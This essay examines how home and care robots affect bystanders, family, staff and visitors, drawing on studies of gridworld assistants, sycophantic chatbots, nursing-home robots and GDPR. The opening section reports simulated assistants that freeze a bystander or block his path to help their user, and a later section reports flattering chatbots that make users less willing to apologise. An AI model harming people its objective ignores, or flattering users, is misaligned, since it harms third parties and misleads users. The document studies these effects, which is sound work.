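| Move any box, without having a body | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The difference between the objectives is large for the two assistants without bodies, but small enough to be due to chance for the two with bodies. The layouts were the same for both objectives, so the objective must have caused the large difference. Greater ability did not always make things worse for the bystander. An assistant that maximised the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander less often when it could move any box, perhaps because it had more ways to help the user without getting in anyone's way.

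The power to freeze the bystander had the most striking effect. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-pursuing assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference and froze him to stop it. The other assistant assumed that the bystander would move at random when it calculated the user's empowerment, so it had already accounted for his movements and had less reason to stop them.

Under the paper's definition, any loss above zero counts as disempowerment, so an assistant with no systematic effect on the bystander could disempower him in about 50% of layouts by chance. Only the 96% figure is far above that. The 27% and 31% figures suggest that in most layouts the bystander did at least as well as he would have with the random assistant used as the reference. A random assistant that can freeze people presumably does so now and then for no reason, which makes it fairly easy to improve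 on.

Yang and colleagues also examined the layouts with the most disempowerment. One assistant that could only push boxes pushed them towards the bystander's target and then stood on the target for the rest of the run. Another arranged boxes into a narrow passage and stopped inside it. In both cases the robot did part of the harm by standing in the way, which an assistant without a body could not do. In another layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant never moved the box that trapped him because the user had no need to go there. Many people would judge this less harshly than blocking his way, but both count as disempowerment under the formula if a random assistant would have freed him by accident.

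One remedy is to have the assistant maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tested this in 110 layouts where people had to collect a key before they could score. An assistant that served only the user disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user scored significantly fewer points. It also requires deciding how much weight to give each person, a problem that Russell's compromise between loyal and impartial robots shares. Yang and colleagues counted both people equally and acknowledge that nobody knows the right weights. With several bystanders, the robot would also have to know what each of them can do.

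The simulated people never changed their behaviour in response to the assistant. Ruth's husband might shout at the robot or push it aside, and the harm would last a minute. He might instead give up and stay in his room, and Ruth might not notice for weeks. The simulated user was also indifferent to the bystander, whereas Ruth wants her husband to reach the bathroom and would tell the robot to move. The study therefore cannot show how often home robots will obstruct people, or whether the problem would grow or disappear as a household got used to one. It is good evidence, though, that an assistant can harm someone its objective leaves out, without anyone intending it.

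### Flattery and the other person in the quarrel

When Arthur's robot told him that he was right and his friend didn't deserve him, it also harmed the friend, who lost his chance of an apology. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, which Myra Cheng and colleagues published in Science in March 2026, reports three experiments on this effect with 2,405 people. The experiments tested chatbots and written replies, not robots.

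In the first two experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in one of four disputes from an online forum, whose members had decided that the person asking for advice was in the wrong. Participants read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. Those who read the endorsement were 28% less willing to make amends in one experiment and 21% less willing in the other. In the third, 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. A flattering chatbot reduced their willingness to make amends by 10%, or about half a point on a seven-point scale. The third result is probably the best guide to ordinary use, because these people were discussing their own quarrels.

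Participants also wrote messages to the other person. About 75% of those who received disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who received flattering ones. The researchers did not check whether any real quarrel ended sooner. They had found that people often took neutral replies as approval, so they did not include a neutral condition. It is therefore unclear how much of the gap arose because flattery made people less willing to apologise or admit fault, and how much because criticism made them more willing.

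Making the robot sound less warm would probably not solve the problem. Flattery had about the same effect on people's willingness to make amends whether the reply was warm or machine-like, and whether participants thought it came from a person or an AI. The flattering replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view. A robot could ask Arthur how the quarrel looked to his friend, but this would need to be tested to see if it helps.

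This harm comes from the system's objective, which is to please the person talking to it and takes no account of anyone absent. It is unclear whether a robot would be worse than a chatbot. Arthur may hear from his robot every day, which could add to the effect, but the robot may also meet the friend and hear the other side. The participants were 38 on average and lived in the United States, so the results may not apply to an 85-year-old who has known his friend for sixty years.

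### Do people visit less?

Critics have long predicted that companion robots will reduce human contact. *Ethical perceptions towards real-world use of companion robots with older people* (Bradwell, Winnington and colleagues, 2020) summarises the debate. Sparrow and Sparrow thought care homes under financial pressure might replace staff with robots, and argued that any reduction in human contact would be indefensible. Others expect robots to give residents, staff and families something to talk about. Some point out that human carers can be tired, rushed or even abusive, so a small loss of contact might be acceptable if the remaining contact were better.

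Bradwell and colleagues surveyed 67 exhibition visitors who had handled robotic pets. Reduced human contact was the concern they raised most often unprompted, but only seven of them raised it. When the visitors rated a list of concerns from 1 to 7, reduced human contact averaged 3.06, well below the concern that poorer people could not afford the robots (4.72). The visitors were 28 on average, so these are mostly the views of people who might one day buy a robot for a grandparent.

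*Exploring the role of human-following robots in supporting the mobility and wellbeing* reports older people's predictions about a robot that follows its user around. A 76-year-old woman joked that she might invite people to see it, "but that would only be the once". A 74-year-old woman doubted that it would affect people's visits to her, but thought it could help her carry things when she went to see friends nearby.

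None of this is evidence of what families do once a robot arrives. A daughter who gets a message every evening that her father is well might stop dropping in, or she might come just as often and play cards with him instead of counting his tablets. Researchers could find out by giving robots to a random half of a group of households and counting visits and phone calls in all of them.

*Artificial intelligence-enabled social robots for facilitating social interactions in patients with dementia*, a systematic review, describes a study that placed Sota, a small talking robot, in areas where care residents could meet it, and recorded their voices for four days. After the robot arrived, the average number of conversations with care workers rose from 11.3 to 14.5, and with other residents from 1.5 to 10.3. This contradicts the prediction that people will talk to the robot instead of each other,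 at least over four days. But the study's only comparison was with the period before the robot arrived, and almost anything new in the room might get people talking.

A review of robotic pets, *How do “robopets” impact the health and well‐being of residents*, found similar effects in many studies. Residents talked about the pets with each other, and staff joked with residents about them. Staff in one study thought that talking to the pet gave residents the confidence to talk to people. These effects seem to come from the robot's presence, since people can enjoy talking about a pet that has no objective. They also depend on how staff use the robot. A robotic seal in the lounge can start a conversation among several people, but if staff leave it with a resident in her bedroom, it may replace human company.

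### Staff workload

The largest body of evidence on staff comes from Japan. *Robots and labor in the service sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026) analysed a 2017 survey of 857 nursing homes, 26% of which had at least one robot. Well-managed homes may be more likely both to buy robots and to keep their staff, so simply comparing homes with and without robots could mislead. The researchers therefore used differences between regional governments, some of which planned to subsidise many more robots per home than others. If those plans were otherwise unrelated to staffing, any extra staff in the heavily subsidised regions should be due to the robots.

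By this method, robots increased the number of care workers by 28% and nurses by 39%, according to Stanford University (2026). The homes also had less difficulty keeping staff. All the growth was in flexible contracts, which are often part-time. These results count against the prediction that homes will replace their carers with robots.

But the effect is suspiciously large. The average home had 42 care workers, so an increase of 28% means about 12 more people, while the subsidy was at most about $1,000 per robot. Regions with generous subsidies may have differed from others in some way the researchers did not measure, although they checked for many differences. The survey also did not record hours, so a home that replaced one full-time carer with two part-time ones would appear to have added staff even if its residents got no more care. In the raw data, homes with robots had 0.72 care workers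 per resident and those without had 0.68, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

The survey is also weak evidence about companion robots, because most of the robots monitored residents in bed or helped staff to lift and move them. Only 2.8% of the homes had a robot for communication. A carer with a bad back may stay in her job because a robot makes lifting easier, but a talking robot does not give her that help.

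*Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* (Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston, 2024), another Japanese study, followed homes over time and found that as robots took over particular tasks, care workers put more effort into "human touch" tasks. Homes with robots also used physical restraints less and had fewer pressure ulcers, the sores that people get from lying in one position. A nurse who can see from a monitor that a resident is getting up may have less reason to strap him in. However, these are associations, and homes that buy robots may also be improving care in other ways. According to a research brief from the Cato Institute, an American think tank, robots that help residents move about were also associated with more falls, possibly because frail people were attempting more.

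Robots can also add to the workload. *Robots in Assisted Living Facilities* reviewed 69 studies, 27 of which relied on researchers, nursing staff or relatives to run the sessions. Few of the studies examined the effect on professional carers, although many cited staff shortages as a reason for the research. Some found that operating the robot was a burden. It is also unclear whether staff need to be present, since two studies got better results with less staff involvement and three with more. In one trial of Paro, however, carers felt less burdened when there were more sessions.

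A robot's effect on carers' workload depends heavily on how the home uses it. If a robot needs a carer beside it for 20 minutes with each of 12 residents, it takes up four hours of staff time. That time might be worthwhile if the carer enjoys the session with the resident, but it saves no labour. If the manager has already cut a shift because the home has a robot, the remaining staff will have more to do.

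*Ethical Aspects of the Use of Social Robots in Elderly Care* (2025), a review of ethical concerns, also predicts that carers will lose skills they no longer practise, as users may. It quotes a 2011 book in German reporting that older people were very critical of care robots and would assume that a home with robots had too few nurses. A robot's presence could therefore put families off a home, even if the home had hired more staff.

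### When the robot comes between patient and family

Telepresence robots, which are roughly video-call screens on mobile bases, are meant to connect people. *The Impact of Telepresence Robots on Family Caregivers and Residents* reports interviews with relatives and care-home residents who used them. A daughter who lived far away played the ukulele for her father, and a resident had long talks with two of her grandchildren. These families valued the calls, but interviews cannot show whether anyone visited less because they could call.

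The calls also changed relations between families and staff. *Living with a robot at home* describes a relative in Canada who called and watched through the robot as a staff member cared for the resident. The relative thanked the staff member, who found this motivating. Staff also reported that regular calls made some residents with dementia less lonely and agitated, and more cooperative during care. In *Working with a robot in hospital and long-term care homes*, a coordinator described a daughter who could not visit before her mother's sudden death and was grateful for the calls they had had.

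The same paper suggests that the robot helps when families and staff already get on. If they distrust each other, the camera might make things worse, because a carer may feel that a hostile son is inspecting her work. The resident may also not want her son to see her being washed. In Canada, staff made sure that the call respected the resident's privacy, so that protection came from how the robot was deployed and not from the robot itself.

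Calls can also upset people. *Using a Robot to Address the Well-Being, Social Isolation, and Loneliness* reports that families were grateful to see their relatives and got a better idea of their health. But some residents became agitated afterwards. A woman with dementia, for example, may not understand why her daughter's face has vanished. Staff had to deal with the distress, which discouraged some of them from using the robot.

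Chita-Tegmark and Scheutz cite interviews with people looking after relatives with dementia, usually spouses. These carers wanted a robot to play favourite songs, invite carer and relative to dance, and answer for them when their relative kept asking the same question. They also wanted it to act as a neutral third party that would get their relative to take medicine, exercise or stop eating unhealthy food, because they found it painful to restrict someone they loved.

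This could spare a marriage many arguments. But the robot would not be neutral, because the wife would have chosen its instructions. Her husband might resist less because he took the instruction for a doctor's order, or he might be angry with the robot instead of with her. María's son Matthew could use a robot in the same way, to press his own view of the risks without arguing with his mother. In such cases the effect comes mainly from how people use the robot, and the person giving the orders should be willing to admit it.

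A robot that speaks about a patient can also change what other people think of him. In an experiment that Chita-Tegmark and Scheutz describe, people read about a robot summarising a patient's progress to a health worker. The robot's language stressed either how well he had complied with the treatment plan or his choices and difficulties. People thought the patient more competent, honest and self-disciplined when the robot stressed his choices and difficulties.

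Such impressions can have serious effects. Chita-Tegmark and Scheutz also cite a study in which doctors were three times more likely to recommend intensive care for an imaginary patient described as upbeat and courageous than for one described as sad and discouraged. Neither study tested a robot's reports on real patients. But if a robot sends a daughter weekly summaries that list only refused walks and missed tablets, she may come to see her father as difficult. The robot's maker chooses what it reports, so the maker should let the father read each summary before his daughter does.

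### Visitors who never agreed to be recorded

A neighbour who drops in on Joan for coffee may talk about her divorce or her cancer treatment in front of a robot with a microphone. Joan accepted the maker's terms of service when she set the robot up, but her neighbour has never seen them. Any device that listens for Joan's voice will pick up other voices too, but the robot's objective can add to the problem. If its measure of wellbeing includes social contact, it has to detect who visits and how often.

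People do not always worry about privacy. It was the lowest-rated of the seven concerns in Bradwell and colleagues' survey, at 2.17 out of 7. But the visitors surveyed had been playing with robotic pets, and might have answered differently about a talking robot that sends recordings to a company. Earlier studies of older people and family carers, which Bradwell and colleagues cite, did find concern about privacy.

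The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) leaves a gap here because it does not apply to an individual who handles personal data "in the course of a purely personal or household activity". If the robot films Joan's birthday tea and she keeps the video for herself, the GDPR places no obligations on her towards her guests, just as if she had used her own camera.

The exemption does not cover companies. According to its preamble, the regulation still applies to businesses that provide the means for household processing. A maker that receives a recording of the neighbour's voice and decides how to use it therefore needs a legal basis. It could get her consent or argue that it has a legitimate interest in the recording that her rights do not outweigh. Stricter conditions apply if it uses information about her health. A care home cannot rely on the exemption either, so a visitor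 there has legal rights against the home that she would not have against Joan, even if both use the same robot.

The household exemption also has limits outdoors. František Ryneš, a Czech man, put up a camera after attacks on his house, and it also filmed the public footpath and the entrance to the house opposite. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice held, under the law that preceded the GDPR, that this was not a purely household activity, though it accepted that protecting his home and family could be a legitimate reason for filming. By the same reasoning, a robot that films the street while it brings in Joan's shopping would probably fall outside the exemption. It is less clear whether the exemption would apply if Joan's daughter used the robot to watch a paid carer in the kitchen, which is part of Joan's home but also the carer's workplace.

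Even where the neighbour has rights, she may be unable to use them. She cannot ask the company to delete a recording of her voice if she does not know it exists, and the company may not know whose voice it is. Trying to identify every visitor so that they could exercise their rights would make the intrusion worse.

Better design would help more than longer terms of service. A robot could process speech on the device and discard voices it does not recognise, and a light could show when it is sending sound elsewhere. If the maker wants to measure social contact, the robot could record that Joan had a visitor for an hour without storing who it was or what they discussed. A switch could also stop recording while guests are there, provided it leaves fall detection on so that Joan does not have to choose between their privacy and her own safety.
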